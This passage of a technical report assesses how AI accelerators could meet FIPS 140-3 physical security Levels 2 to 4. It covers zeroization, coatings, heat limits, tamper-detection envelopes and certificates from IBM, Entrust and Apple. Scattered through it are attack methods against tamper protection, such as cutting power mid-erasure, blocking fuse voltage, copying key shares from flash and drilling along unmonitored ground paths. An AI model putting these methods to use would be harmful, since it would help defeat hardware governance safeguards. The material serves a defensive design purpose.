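At every level, the module must have a way to zeroize all its unprotected SSPs so that they cannot be retrieved or reused. Level 1 allows a manual procedure, but from Level 2 the module must perform the erasure itself, for example by overwriting the values with zeros or random data, and indicate when it has finished.

The rules that Schaffer sets out give no numerical time limit for zeroization. A module that detects an intrusion must zeroize immediately. For zeroization in general, the vendor must explain why it finishes before an attacker could compromise the SSPs. The tester starts zeroization and checks that claim, then tries to perform cryptographic operations with each erased value. If doubt remains, the vendor must supply more evidence.

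Whether erasure is fast enough depends on the storage and the attack. A chip can overwrite a single key in a register almost instantly. Erasing flash memory takes much longer and needs power throughout, so an attacker who cuts the power at the right moment may interrupt it.

The duty to zeroize has two useful exceptions:

- SSPs encrypted with an approved algorithm can stay. A vendor can encrypt a large store of keys under one master key and erase only the master key.
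- SSPs protected by a validated module embedded inside the larger one can also stay.

The second exception could weaken a claim about an accelerator card, because NIST's wording sets no minimum physical level for the embedded module. A vendor could validate a security processor at physical Level 2 and then build it into a card with a Level 3 enclosure. When someone opens the enclosure, the card could erase its own keys but leave those in the security processor. A buyer should therefore look up both certificates and check which module holds the attestation key.

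Level 4 has a stricter zeroization requirement. According to atsec, zeroizing all SSPs, protected and unprotected, must return the module to its factory state. A regulator would need to know whether that state includes the device identity key, because an accelerator that keeps the key after zeroization may still be able to pass as intact.

### One chip or several

The choice of embodiment makes little difference at Level 3 but a large one at Level 4. The FIPS 140-2 rules compare as follows:

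| | Single-chip | Multiple-chip embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | Hard, opaque coating, or an enclosure that is likely to wreck the module if forced | Hard potting around the circuitry, or a strong enclosure with a response at any covers |
| Level 4 | Hard, opaque coating that resists removal | Tamper-detection envelope with automatic zeroization |

At Level 4, the multiple-chip envelope has to detect an attack and respond to it. The single-chip coating is passive, with no sensor and nothing to erase the keys when an attack starts. Prying it off has to carry a high risk of ruining the chip, and any solvent that dissolves it should be likely to damage the chip too.

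NIST's *Implementation Guidance for FIPS PUB 140-1 and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2002), written for the predecessor to FIPS 140-2, already had an entry on testing Level 4 envelopes that applied only to embedded and standalone modules.

The single-chip option probably survives in the edition of ISO/IEC 19790 that FIPS 140-3 uses. The detailed list of changes that atsec published in 2020 doesn't mention the loss of the coating option, which would have been a major change for chipmakers. The contents page of ISO/IEC (2012) also still lists a clause with separate requirements for each embodiment. The short summaries by atsec and AMD describe detection around the whole module at Level 4 without mentioning an exception for single chips, but they compress the rules for all three embodiments into a line or two.

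Classifying a multi-die package as single-chip could therefore make Level 4 much easier to reach. If the CMVP accepted the whole package as one chip, the vendor could seek Level 4 with a removal-resistant coating, EFP and protection against faults. If the CMVP classed it as multiple-chip embedded, the vendor would need an envelope around the dies and the HBM, with power for its sensors and a way for heat to escape. Both products could carry the same physical security level, but only the second would have to erase its keys when someone drilled into it.

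### What changed from FIPS 140-2, and what the 2025 edition alters

The physical requirements in FIPS 140-3 differ from the old ones mainly at the upper levels:

- Level 3 modules now need EFP or EFT. FIPS 140-2 required this only at Level 4 and let the vendor choose. At Level 4, FIPS 140-3 accepts only EFP.
- Protection against fault induction is new at Level 4.
- Seals need unique identifiers at Levels 3 and 4.
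- Zeroization covers all unprotected SSPs, including public ones. The old rule covered only secret values.

The first change moved many physical security requirements from Level 4 to Level 3. By atsec's count, going from Level 2 to Level 3 added 13 physical security assertions under FIPS 140-2 and adds 30 under FIPS 140-3, while going from Level 3 to Level 4 added 27 and now adds 14. An old Level 3 certificate is not equivalent to a new one, because FIPS 140-2 did not require Level 3 modules to be tested outside their normal temperature and voltage range.

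The 2025 edition rearranges the physical requirements and may change some of them. The list of changes in the foreword to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) doesn't specifically mention physical security, but the contents page lists separate clauses for EFP and EFT.

The page counts suggest a larger reorganization of the test standard. In the 2017 edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology*, the general physical tests take up about 6 pages and the tests for particular embodiments about 11. In the 2025 edition (ISO/IEC, 2025), the general tests take up about 11 pages and the embodiment tests about 5. The physical security clause is 21 pages long in both. The 2025 edition probably moves requirements common to all three embodiments into the general clause, but page counts can't show whether the single-chip option at Level 4 remains. A vendor that depends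 on that option should check the new text before designing a product for the late 2020s.

The new edition also covers device attestation, which could matter more for governed accelerators than any change to coatings. atsec's *Highlights from ICMC 2025* (2025) reports that Carolyn French, in a conference talk, listed attestation, secure containers and localized error states among the edition's new concepts and identified areas where the CMVP would have to issue guidance. The new edition does not affect FIPS 140-3 certificates until the CMVP adopts it.

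### Non-invasive attacks

FIPS 140-3 rates defenses against non-invasive attacks, such as power measurement, separately from physical security. According to atsec, vendors must document any defenses they implement, and Levels 3 and 4 also require testing.

The CMVP does not appear to test non-invasive security yet. The certificate for Apple's key-storage module, which is hardware with physical security Level 3, lists non-invasive security as "not applicable". No entry in NIST's guidance log from July 2023 to November 2026 introduces such tests. Vendors can watch for a change in SP 800-140F, the NIST publication for this section, where any approved test metrics would appear.

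Test methods exist in ISO/IEC 17825, *Information technology* (2024), which sets metrics for Levels 3 and 4 of the 2012 requirements. The 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 includes that standard in its annex on non-invasive attacks, so adopting this edition might prompt the CMVP to start testing.

Even then, the module's boundary would affect how much the result meant, because ISO/IEC 17825 has the laboratory test through the inputs and outputs available there. For a card, these would include the power connector, where the regulators and capacitors blur the small current variations that reveal a key. A holder who removes those parts can measure much closer to the die.

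## Meeting Level 2 and Level 3 with an accelerator package

Nvidia's H100 is the clearest public case of an AI accelerator with a FIPS 140-3 level. NIST's list of validated modules includes a hardware module named "H100 Tensor Core GPU" under certificate #5446, dated July 28, 2026. Corsec gives its level as 2. Neither source gives the embodiment, the boundary, the hardware versions, the level in each area or the physical evidence the laboratory relied on. Anyone planning to rely on the certificate should first look for these details in the security policy.

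### What follows from the H100's Level 2

A buyer can still infer a minimum physical security level from the overall level. Physical security always applies to a hardware module, so the H100's physical level is at least 2. It could be 3, as with Apple's key-storage module. By the same reasoning, the H100 has at least Level 2 for SSP management, so it can erase its own unprotected SSPs and signal when it has finished.

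The overall level does not show which form of the H100 the laboratory tested. Nvidia's datasheet lists a flat SXM module that draws up to 700 W and an air-cooled PCIe card that draws 300 to 350 W. One certificate could cover both if the cryptographic boundary is a block on the die, but if the boundary is the PCIe card, the SXM module has no certified physical protection.

The evidence on the module's boundary is mixed. Nvidia named its module after the whole GPU, while other chip companies name theirs after the security block, as in AMD's certificates for its "ASP Cryptographic CoProcessor" and Micron's for a "Controller Sub Chip Security Subsystem". Nvidia's choice of name suggests a wide boundary. But NAND Research (2024) describes the H100's security as anchored in a root of trust on the die, which is a block of hardware that the rest of the chip relies on for its identity and firmware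 checks. A narrow boundary could naturally be drawn around that block, and a marketing name is only weak evidence against it.

Nvidia aimed for Level 2 but could have aimed lower. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* page, which lists certificates with their levels, shows Qualcomm's Crypto Engine Core, also a hardware module, at Level 1.

### Vera and the other modules in the queue

The next Nvidia certificate will probably be for the Vera PSC module. sec-certs recorded it in the CMVP's queue on August 21, 2026 with the status "Cost Recovery". According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, a module reaches that status only after the laboratory has finished testing and signed a letter recommending validation. The Vera PSC module moved to "Pending Review" four days later and to "Review" on September 16, and was still there on November 6.

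The queue does not list a level or an embodiment, and NIST warns that being listed does not guarantee a certificate. A glossary in Nvidia's networking documentation describes the platform security controller as an embedded security engine that Nvidia uses in some of its hardware. This supports the guess that the boundary is a block within the Vera processor. Vera is a general-purpose processor that works alongside Nvidia's accelerators, so its certificate would not cover the accelerator next to it. If Nvidia uses the same engine in its GPUs, the certificate could shorten a later validation of those GPUs.

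NIST's list of modules under test showed 225 modules on November 28, none of them from Nvidia, although one entry was hidden. A buyer of a newer Nvidia accelerator should not assume that certificate #5446 covers it.

Two other entries on that list, both from Marvell, could set a precedent for Level 3. Marvell designs custom chips for data-center companies, and its "eHSM32 Level 3 embedded Hardware Security Module" and a related module, eHSM64, have been listed since March 2024. Judging by their names, both appear to be security blocks for use inside larger chips. If they pass, their security policies would show what a laboratory accepts as Level 3 protection for such a block.

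### Level 2 for a package

Most accelerator packages are already close to Level 2 because a metal lid hides the dies. The vendor still has to show that nobody can take the lid off and glue it back without leaving a mark. Hobbyists regularly remove the lids of desktop processors to improve cooling, and many put them back, so ordinary lid adhesive may not be enough. A bead of colored epoxy along the seam would be a cheap improvement, since it would crack if the lid moved.

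In a package with no lid, silicon conceals the dies' circuits because it is opaque to visible light, but the capacitors and markings on the surrounding substrate are visible. Their visibility does not matter if the module is a security block inside the die. If the module is the whole package, the vendor can cover the exposed substrate with opaque resin and leave the tops of the dies bare for the cooler.

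On a card, the heat sink and backplate can serve as the enclosure, with seals over the screws. The seals must last for years on hot metal. An adhesive that dries out produces false evidence of tampering, and one that softens lets an attacker peel the seal off intact. If technicians have to remove the cooler to replace the thermal paste, every card in a data center will eventually have a broken seal, and a broken seal will be weak evidence of tampering. The vendor should therefore seal a layer below the one that technicians remove.

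### What existing Level 3 hardware looks like

Level 3 requires the package or card to resist an attacker who does not care about leaving visible signs of tampering. The most useful model for an accelerator card is the nShield 5s, a plug-in card that generates and stores cryptographic keys for banks, certificate authorities and similar customers. Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) declares the card to be a multiple-chip embedded module at Level 3 in every applicable area, including physical security.

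Entrust draws the boundary along the heat sink and the outer edge of the potting on the top and bottom of the circuit board. Hard resin protects the circuitry where heat does not need to escape, and the metal heat sink covers the side where it does. The wording suggests that parts of the board beyond the potting, such as the edge connector, are outside the module. Entrust excludes no components, so it did not have to argue that any chip under the resin is irrelevant to security.

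The policy covers two versions with the same circuit board assembly, one sold as a separate card and one that Entrust builds into its network appliances. The protection is part of the card, so a customer gets the same physical level in either product. An accelerator vendor that supplies many server makers would want the same arrangement. Section 7 of the policy has separate tables for the physical mechanisms, EFP or EFT, and the hardness test temperatures, and an accelerator vendor will eventually have to fill in the same three.

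At least one vendor besides Entrust has reached Level 3 with a plug-in card. sec-certs' *Certificate #3788* describes the CNN35XX-NFBE, a PCIe adapter for key management that reached Level 3 under FIPS 140-2 as a multiple-chip embedded module. That certificate is now historical because NIST changed its key agreement rules, a change unrelated to the card's physical security. A CNN35XX-NFBE family from another vendor, JISA Softech, received certificate #5219 in March 2026.

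These cards handle keys and signatures, so they need far less power than an accelerator. The nShield 5s uses an NXP QorIQ T1042, an embedded processor of a kind also found in network equipment. Small tokens are easier still, because a maker can fill the whole casing with epoxy and hardly affect its temperature. NIST validated one such token, the Trusted Key Token from the Vietnamese company Mobile-ID, on June 16, 2026 (certificate #5331), but NIST's list does not give its level or embodiment.

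Apple's Secure Key Store is the better comparison for a security block on a die. NIST's list shows two certificates for each recent version of the module:

| Version | Certificates with physical Level 3 in the name | Certificates without it |
|---|---|---|
| 13.0 | #5289 | #5307 |
| 14.0 | #5304 | #5303 |
| 18.3 | #5305, #5306 | None |

Both entries for the coming version, OS 27, also have physical Level 3 in their names. Apple's earlier policies claimed only physical Level 2 for older processors and watch chips. Apple may since have dropped the weaker packages from its range or paid to test more of them. Apple reaches physical Level 3 in chips it puts into millions of consumer products, so the protection must fit normal chip packaging and a normal production line.

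The analogy is limited because an accelerator's silicon has to press against metal for cooling. A phone processor gives off only a few watts, so its maker can mold plastic over it.

### How much heat a coating would trap

Heat that has to cross a flat layer raises the temperature on the hot side by

ΔT = P·L/(k·A)

where P is the power in watts, L the thickness of the layer in meters, k the thermal conductivity of its material in watts per meter-kelvin, and A the area in square meters. Take 700 W and assume that it leaves evenly through a package 55 mm by 55 mm, an area of 0.003025 m². For 1 mm of epoxy with a conductivity of 1 W/m·K, the rise is 700 × 0.001 / (1 × 0.003025), or about 231 °C.

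Other layers give the following results. The conductivities are typical values assumed for the calculation.

| Layer between package and cooler | Thickness | Conductivity (W/m·K) | Added temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoxy | 1 mm | 1 | 231 °C |
| Polyimide film | 0.1 mm | 0.12 | 193 °C |
| Stainless steel | 2 mm | 15 | 31 °C |
| Heat-conducting epoxy | 0.1 mm | 3 | 8 °C |
| Copper | 2 mm | 400 | 1 °C |

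Polyimide, the plastic film that manufacturers use for flexible circuits, is a common base for tamper-sensing layers, which matter at Level 4.

These figures add to the temperature the package would reach anyway. Chips of this kind generally have to stay below about 100 °C, and cooling water or air may arrive at 30 or 40 °C, which leaves a rise of about 60 °C for everything between the silicon and the coolant. Either the epoxy or the polyimide alone would add several times that much. The chip would slow itself down and then switch off long before reaching the calculated temperature.

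At 350 W, the upper figure for the PCIe card, the additions fall by half, to 116 °C for the epoxy and 96 °C for the polyimide, which is still too much. If a designer could let the coating add 10 °C at 700 W, the ordinary epoxy could be no more than 0.043 mm thick and the polyimide about 0.005 mm. Epoxy that thin, less than the width of a human hair, would offer little resistance to a scalpel.

The assumed package area understates how much the coating would raise the temperature. A lid spreads heat sideways before it reaches the cooler, but in a package without a lid, most of the heat leaves through the back of the compute die. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Hopper H100 SXM5 Pictured* puts the H100's die at 814 mm², a little over a quarter of the assumed area. If the die alone gave off 500 W, 1 mm of epoxy on its back would add about 614 °C.

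The real figures could also be lower, because the datasheet's 700 W is for the whole SXM module, including parts outside the package, and a little heat escapes downward through the board. Neither correction is large enough to make a plastic coating workable. Filled epoxies that conduct heat well are a more serious option at 0.1 mm, and manufacturers already use similar materials to join chips to lids. But a layer that thin serves only as glue, so the metal above it has to provide the strength.

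For comparison, if a security card's processor gives off 10 W through an area 20 mm by 20 mm, the same 1 mm of ordinary epoxy adds only 25 °C. This is why makers of key-storage hardware have much more freedom to encase their circuits in resin.

### Which surfaces a vendor can cover

The calculation rules out plastic over the top of the package. It leaves nearly every other surface available.

| Surface | Suitable protection |
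|---|---|
| Tops of compute dies and HBM stacks | Metal, with a thin heat-conducting layer |
| Space under the lid, beside the dies | Hard epoxy |
| Seam between lid and substrate | Hard epoxy |
| Gap between package and board | Hard underfill |
| Voltage regulators | Heat-conducting filler, then a metal cover |
| Back of the board below the package | Hard potting, if the parts there stay cool enough |
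| Connectors | None; signals must pass |

The bonded lid is the central part of a Level 3 package. Copper conducts heat well, but a small milling machine can cut it. This matters less over the dies, because a cutter that goes slightly too deep hits silicon and probably kills the chip. Beside the dies, most lids cover an empty space. An attacker could cut a window there and reach in from the side while leaving the dies working, and the module would fail Level 3. Filling the space with hard epoxy forces the attacker to dig through material bonded to the dies, the substrate and the lid.

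An attacker may also try to remove the lid in one piece, so the bond should be strong enough that prying tears the substrate or cracks a die. Heat can weaken the bond. Some manufacturers join the die to the lid with indium, which melts at about 157 °C, and many adhesives weaken at lower temperatures. The laboratory tests hardness only up to the highest temperature that the vendor states, so a bond can pass and still fail when an attacker heats it further on a hot plate. A vendor that is worried about the holder attacking the module should choose an adhesive that stays hard up to temperatures that damage the chip.

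Stainless steel resists cutting better than copper, but the table shows that it makes the package run hotter. A possible compromise is a steel frame around the edges with copper over the dies. The designer also has to allow for thermal expansion. Silicon, copper, epoxy and the substrate expand by different amounts as they warm up, and a rigid filler passes the resulting stress on to the solder joints. A package that heats and cools with every job could crack after a year or two even if no one attacks it.

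The underside is harder to judge. If the module is the package, its lower wall is the substrate, a stack of thin resin and copper layers with thousands of solder balls. An attacker can melt the solder, lift the package off the board and mill in from below. Removing the package does not breach the module, because the vendor sold it as a loose part. The vendor would have to show that milling into the substrate will probably cut enough power and signal wires to stop the module working. Routing the sensitive wires through the middle layers, above dense copper planes, would help. On a card, hard underfill and potting can fix the package to the board, so that prying it off is likely to destroy the package.

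Technicians cannot replace a failed regulator or capacitor potted in hard resin, so a fault in a part worth a few dollars can mean scrapping an accelerator worth tens of thousands.

### Covers and openings for cooling

A module without covers does not need to respond to a cover being opened, and a lid that the factory bonds permanently in place can count as part of a strong enclosure. A screwed-on heat sink that forms part of the enclosure is more likely to count as a cover, in which case the card would need a switch beneath the heat sink and possibly a battery.

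Accelerators often depend on the server for cooling. Nvidia's PCIe version of the H100 has a passive heat sink that relies on air the server blows through it. Flat modules often ship without a cooler, and the server maker fits its own heat sink or water-cooled plate. If that part belonged to the enclosure, installing or servicing it would erase the keys, so the boundary should run along a metal surface underneath it.

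The extra layer's effect on temperature is tolerable. With 2 mm of copper and another 0.05 mm of thermal paste at 5 W/m·K, the same 700 W would add about 3.5 °C. If the chip already runs close to its temperature limit, the vendor may have to lower the clock speed slightly to compensate.

The same choice also avoids the problem of straight ventilation slots, because the cooling air passes over the fins outside the module and never enters it. The designer needs a solid plate between the fins and the circuits, with no gaps at the edges or around the screws. The metal then also has to carry away the regulators' heat. If the regulators are 90 percent efficient, delivering 700 W to the package wastes about 78 W, enough to overheat them under plain potting.

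### Erasing a key that is in fuses

The chip cannot reset a key stored in one-time fuses to its blank state, because programming changes each fuse's bit in one direction only. It can instead overwrite the key by blowing every remaining fuse, so that all the bits read as ones. For a random 256-bit key, that means blowing about 128 more fuses.

Blowing fuses to erase a key works only if the chip has enough power. Programming a fuse usually takes a higher voltage than reading one, and that voltage may come from a regulator on the board. A holder who wants to keep the key can disconnect that supply or block the erase command before it reaches the chip. A vendor that relies on this method should generate the programming voltage inside the boundary and store enough energy there to complete the erasure. The vendor should also check whether a microscope can distinguish fuses blown at the factory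 from fuses the module blew later, since a patient attacker could use that difference to read the erased key.

Another method is to make the fuse value useless on its own. Suppose the fuses hold a random value F and a small rewritable memory holds another random value S, each 256 bits long. The chip combines them bit by bit with exclusive-or to get the key K:

K = F ⊕ S

Someone who reads F but not S learns nothing about K, since every possible K remains equally likely. To zeroize the key, the module only has to overwrite S and any working copy of K, which is fast and needs little energy. The laboratory would still have to agree that F no longer counts as an SSP once S is overwritten.

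This helps only if S is stored inside the protected boundary, either in rewritable memory on the die or in battery-backed volatile memory. If S is in the board's firmware flash, the holder can copy the flash on the day the accelerator arrives and restore S after any erasure. Advanced logic chips rarely include flash memory, and a battery in a data-center accelerator is one more part that can fail. Some chips instead use a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives a secret from tiny manufacturing differences between their circuits. A PUF normally needs stored correction data to produce the same secret every time. If the module erases that data to destroy the key, the erasure works only if the holder could not have copied the data beforehand.

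Encryption does not solve this problem. A vendor may leave encrypted SSPs in place, but the decryption key needs non-volatile storage, which in many chips means fuses.

Fuses often also hold a fingerprint of the public key that the chip uses to check its firmware. FIPS 140-3 extends zeroization to unprotected public SSPs, so the vendor should ask the laboratory early whether it must erase this value. Erasing it by blowing its fuses would leave the chip unable to accept any firmware. Commercial buyers would strongly object, since an accidental erasure would make the accelerator unusable, but a regulator might prefer this outcome because a chip that has lost only its identity key may go on computing.

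If a Level 3 package is solidly potted and has no covers, erasure can depend on an operator's command. The holder of a governed accelerator has no reason to give that command, so even a sound erasure method may never run.

### Choosing between EFP and EFT

Accelerators already have much of what EFP needs. They measure their own temperature and slow down or switch off when they get too hot, which protects the silicon from damage. They usually don't switch off when they get too cold, because data centers have little reason to want that, but cold helps an attacker by making memory retain its contents longer. To claim EFP for temperature, the vendor would have to add a lower limit and make sure that the sensor and the circuit that acts on it are both inside the module's boundary, so a sensor on the board does not help if the boundary is the die.

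With EFT, the vendor doesn't have to add new circuits, but the test may take longer. When heating the chip, the tester can stop once the existing thermal shutdown triggers. When cooling it, the tester has to continue to the limit in the test standard if nothing shuts the chip down first. The result is hard to predict because the package's HBM, compute dies and security processor may fail at different temperatures.

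Voltage is harder to handle. At 0.8 V, a package that draws 700 W takes about 875 A, and the current can swing by hundreds of amperes when a calculation starts or stops, which disturbs the supply. EFP thresholds must be wide enough to tolerate these normal disturbances, but this also lets an attacker alter the voltage somewhat without triggering EFP. The security processor can avoid much of this problem if it has its own supply line with a separate monitor, because its current barely changes.

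The vendor also has to decide whether EFP shuts the module down or erases its keys. In a data center with 10,000 accelerators that each average one false alarm per 100 years, about 100 would trip every year. A technician can restart an accelerator that has shut down, but if its keys were erased, the operator has to return it to the manufacturer for new identity keys, if the manufacturer can install new ones at all. Most commercial vendors will therefore choose shutdown.

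For a security block on the die, the best combination may be EFP for voltage and EFT for temperature. Voltage is easy for an attacker to control and easy for the designer to monitor, while cooling a heavy package deeply and keeping it cold takes more effort. A vendor considering Level 4 for a later product should build EFP for both from the start.

### How plausible Level 3 is for each boundary

Physical Level 3 looks most achievable for the on-die security processor. Apple has shown that a block inside a mass-produced chip can reach it, and the block adds almost no heat. The vendor would still have to convince the laboratory that the top of the package is protected well enough. The vendor's argument is fairly strong if the package has a bonded metal lid and a filled cavity. It is open to challenge if the silicon is bare. Silicon is hard and brittle, but failure-analysis engineers routinely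 grind the back of a die thin while keeping it working, and an attacker can do the same. An overall Level 2 with physical Level 3, as Apple has, is a more likely first result than Level 3 throughout, because the vendor would not have to upgrade authentication and the other areas at the same time.

The whole package is a less certain candidate for the module boundary. Metal can cover the top and epoxy can fill the sides, so heat does not rule it out. The substrate is a weak point because it has to serve as a strong wall. There is also no settled precedent for the embodiment, so a vendor would be designing a new package around a claim that the CMVP might reinterpret. The benefit would be certified protection for the wires between the compute dies and the HBM. A vendor that encrypts its memory inside the compute die needs this less and will probably prefer the narrower boundary.

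Entrust's design, which uses potting where the board is cool and metal where it is hot, could plausibly work for a 350 W card with a permanent heat sink. It could also work for a 700 W module if the maker enclosed the board in metal and let customers attach their own cooler to the outside. The obstacle in both cases is commercial, because the vendor would have to sell an accelerator that nobody can repair, redo the mechanical design for each new board, and pay for physical tests on each one. Ordinary customers have not asked for that, so a Level 3 accelerator card will probably appear only if a government or a very large buyer requires one.

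## Meeting Level 4 with an accelerator package

A Level 3 package can pass by being hard to cut, but a Level 4 module must detect a break-in from any direction, even while unplugged, and erase its keys before the intruder reaches them. IBM has sold cards that do this since at least 2000, but they give off much less heat than an AI accelerator and have far fewer external connections.

### How a tamper-detection envelope works

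The envelope is a sheet or shell that carries long, thin, closely spaced conductors winding back and forth. A monitoring circuit passes a small current through the conductors and compares their resistance or capacitance with the expected values. A drill that cuts a conductor breaks the circuit, and a blade that pushes two conductors together shorts them. The spacing determines the smallest hole the envelope can detect. If the gaps are 0.2 mm wide, a 0.3 mm drill has to hit a conductor, but a needle thinner than 0.2 mm might pass between two of them.

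A skilled attacker will try to expose a conductor and solder a bypass around the spot he wants to pierce. Manufacturers can make this harder by stacking several layers with different patterns and by using conductive inks that do not take solder. The seams have to overlap, and any cable that leaves the envelope should follow a folded path so that nobody can push a probe in beside it.

The monitor must run all the time, because an attacker would otherwise unplug the module before cutting into it. A battery powers it when the host is off. For illustration, a 1,000 mAh cell can supply 0.02 mA for 50,000 hours, or about 5.7 years, but it would last only 14 months at 0.1 mA. Designers therefore keep the monitor small and simple so that it draws little current.

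The keys are in volatile memory that runs on the same battery. The monitor can overwrite a few hundred bits of this memory in under a millisecond. In that time, a drill advancing at 10 mm per second moves less than 0.01 mm. The module can keep its other secrets in flash memory, encrypted under a key in the volatile memory.

An attacker who cannot get through the envelope undetected may try to defeat the erasure with cold or an abnormal voltage. The module's EFP sensors must therefore trigger the erasure before the temperature or voltage becomes extreme enough to defeat it.

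### IBM's secure coprocessors

IBM's coprocessors are small computers on a card that store keys and run cryptographic software for banks and other mainframe owners. Cryptsoft's copies of old validation records list a version of the IBM 4758 that received FIPS 140-1 certificate #121 in November 2000, with an overall level of 3 and a physical level of 4. IBM also made a physical Level 3 version, which relied mainly on a contact at the cover for tamper response, while the Level 4 version used a conductive mesh.

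Later cards reached Level 4 overall under FIPS 140-2. Cryptsoft lists the IBM 4765 under certificate #1505, from February 2011. The 4767 followed under NIST's *Certificate #3164*, and sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* dates the 4769's certificate, #4079, to November 2021. The most recent is the 4770, which IBM sells for its mainframes as the Crypto Express8S. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) classes it as a multiple-chip embedded module, as an accelerator card would be.

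In the 4770's security policy, IBM (2023) describes a PCIe card made of two circuit boards, one of which holds the battery. The policy lists the PCIe slot and the battery as the only sources of power, and a slot supplies at most 75 W. Mildly abnormal conditions hold the card in reset with its keys intact, while severe ones erase the keys:

| Condition | Normal operation | Reset, keys kept | Keys erased |
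|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 83 °C | −38 to 0 °C, or 83 to 90 °C | Below −38 °C or above 90 °C |
| 5 V supply | 4.76 to 5.89 V | Below 4.76 V, or 5.89 to 6.28 V | Above 6.28 V |
| 3.3 V supply | Up to 4.2 V | None listed | Above 4.2 V |
| Battery | 2.4 to 4.2 V | None listed | Below 2.4 V or above 4.2 V |

The card also erases its keys if it detects a hole in the mesh or an unusually fast change of temperature. Erasure takes less than a millisecond, and the card never works again because its start-up software cannot finish without the erased secrets. The private half of its identity key remains in flash memory, but it is encrypted, and the key needed to decrypt it has been erased.

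The laboratory tested the casing's hardness at −42 °C and 93 °C, just beyond the temperatures at which the card erases its keys. An attacker who heats or cools the card to make the casing soft or brittle will therefore trigger the sensors before the card leaves the tested range.

If the battery's voltage falls below 2.4 V, the card is permanently disabled, just as it would be after an attack. IBM tells operators to replace a weak battery as soon as possible. An accelerator with this design could become unusable if it is stored for too long.

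The certificates for the 4769 and 4770 had an end date of September 21, 2026, like other late FIPS 140-2 certificates. They do not cover protection against induced faults, a requirement FIPS 140-3 added at Level 4. IBM's record is therefore strong evidence that an envelope can pass, but weaker evidence that a new module can meet every Level 4 requirement.

### Crypto4A's QASM

QASM is a key-storage module from the Canadian company Crypto4A. Crypto4A (2022) announced "Level 3+" validation for an earlier version, but FIPS 140 has no such rating. The current version received certificate #5497 in August 2026, and sec-certs' *QASM Cryptographic Module* lists its overall level as 3. Crypto4A's *QASM Cryptographic Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* also lists Level 3 for physical security, so buyers cannot rely on QASM as a Level 4 module.

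The module's response to an intrusion nevertheless resembles IBM's. The module is an aluminum box with two tamper-evident labels on the outside and two anti-tamper processors inside. Each processor constantly cycles a root key through its memory, probably because static memory can retain an imprint of bits it holds for years. When the module detects an intrusion, it erases the root keys and the key that decrypts its firmware, and can no longer start normally. At −10 °C and 70 °C, it shuts down without erasing the keys.

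Encrypting the firmware is useful for a governed accelerator. If a break-in erases the firmware decryption key along with the identity key, the accelerator can no longer compute or report.

### A Level 4 server enclosure

Private Machines has validated an enclosure for a whole server, the ENFORCER R1. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) describes it as a Level 4 enclosure that immediately erases the module's secrets after physical tampering. Its embodiment is multiple-chip standalone. The names of its four hardware versions match small Supermicro server boards whose processors are rated at up to roughly 100 W, so the enclosure probably has to get rid of more heat than IBM's cards do.

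The certificate's hardware line lists the four versions and then "other excluded components". This suggests that much of the server inside the envelope may be exempt from the requirements, and that a small security unit performs the functions the laboratory tested. A similar arrangement would suit a GPU, so an accelerator vendor should read the exclusions listed in section 1.4 of ENFORCER's security policy.

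sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1* gives May 23, 2026 as the certificate's end date. A successor was waiting for review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R2* (2025). Buyers also have to match names carefully. HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, a page about a business partner, calls a product named ENFORCER SRX1 the first Level 4 certified cloud-ready server, while the certificate covers the ENFORCER R1.

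### Where an accelerator differs

The table compares IBM's 4770 with a large accelerator package. The H100's SXM module draws up to 700 W. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a technical report on secure accelerator hardware, gives 1,200 W for Nvidia's B200. The solder ball count is an estimate for a package 55 mm square with balls 1 mm apart.

| | IBM 4770 | Accelerator package | Level 4 requirement at risk |
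|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | At most 75 W | 700 to 1,200 W | Envelope across the top |
| Connections | At most 164 slot contacts, plus battery | About 2,900 solder balls | Envelope across the underside |
| Temperature | Up to 83 °C | Up to about 100 °C at the die | EFP for temperature |
| Supply | Steady 5 V and 3.3 V | About 0.8 V, with large swings in current | EFP for voltage |
| Installation | Plugs into a slot | Soldering at around 240 °C | Constant monitoring, erasable key memory |

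The cold plate, a metal block with liquid flowing through it, has to press against the top of the package, where the envelope also needs a sensing layer. An ordinary plastic sensing film 0.1 mm thick would add about 193 °C at 700 W. Ceramic is a better candidate. A 0.5 mm sheet of aluminum nitride, which conducts heat at about 170 W/m·K, would add only 0.7 °C at the same power, plus a few degrees for the joint that attaches it. Manufacturers can already embed metal tracks in ceramics of this kind. But the sheet is brittle, and the monitor would register a crack caused by ordinary heating and cooling as drilling.

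The underside is harder to protect because the solder balls and the wiring above them have to pass through the sensing layer. Most of the balls carry power or ground, many in parallel. An attacker could drill along a single ground connection, through copper that no sensor monitors, and the accelerator would keep running on the other ground connections. Designers can offset the vertical connections from one substrate layer to the next, so that a straight hole has to cross a monitored conductor. The sensing layer still needs a gap for each of the 2,900 connections, and it has to measure tiny electrical changes next to hundreds of amperes of fluctuating current.

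IBM's temperature limits would not work for an accelerator, whose die can exceed 90 °C in normal use and heats up quickly when a job starts. A designer could put the key memory and its sensor in a cooler part of the package and set the limits for that spot, but the sensor would then react late to an attacker who heats or cools the die directly.

IBM's lower voltage limit is about 5 percent below the nominal 5 V. On a 0.8 V supply, the same margin is 0.04 V. A current swing of 400 A across a tenth of a milliohm produces a drop that large, so an accelerator with this limit would keep resetting during ordinary work. As at Level 3, the vendor can solve this by giving the security processor a separate, closely monitored supply, but Level 4 does not allow EFT as an alternative.

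The envelope cannot protect the package during soldering, because ordinary batteries do not survive the heat and a package with IBM's temperature limits would erase its keys. The manufacturer therefore has to activate the envelope and install the keys afterward, often at another company's factory. Anyone who alters the package before then could end up with a compromised accelerator that carries genuine keys.

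### The FlexHEG enclosure

Petrie and Aarne's report describes FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a proposal for accelerators that can prove how their holders have used them. The design has a processor that checks the accelerator's work and a secure enclosure that protects both. The report gives several options for the enclosure rather than a finished design.

The enclosure could surround one chip, a circuit board, a tray of accelerators or an entire rack. Its sensors could measure the capacitance or resistance of a conductive mesh, or how radio waves travel inside the enclosure. A network of independent sensors would prevent an attacker from defeating the system at a single point.

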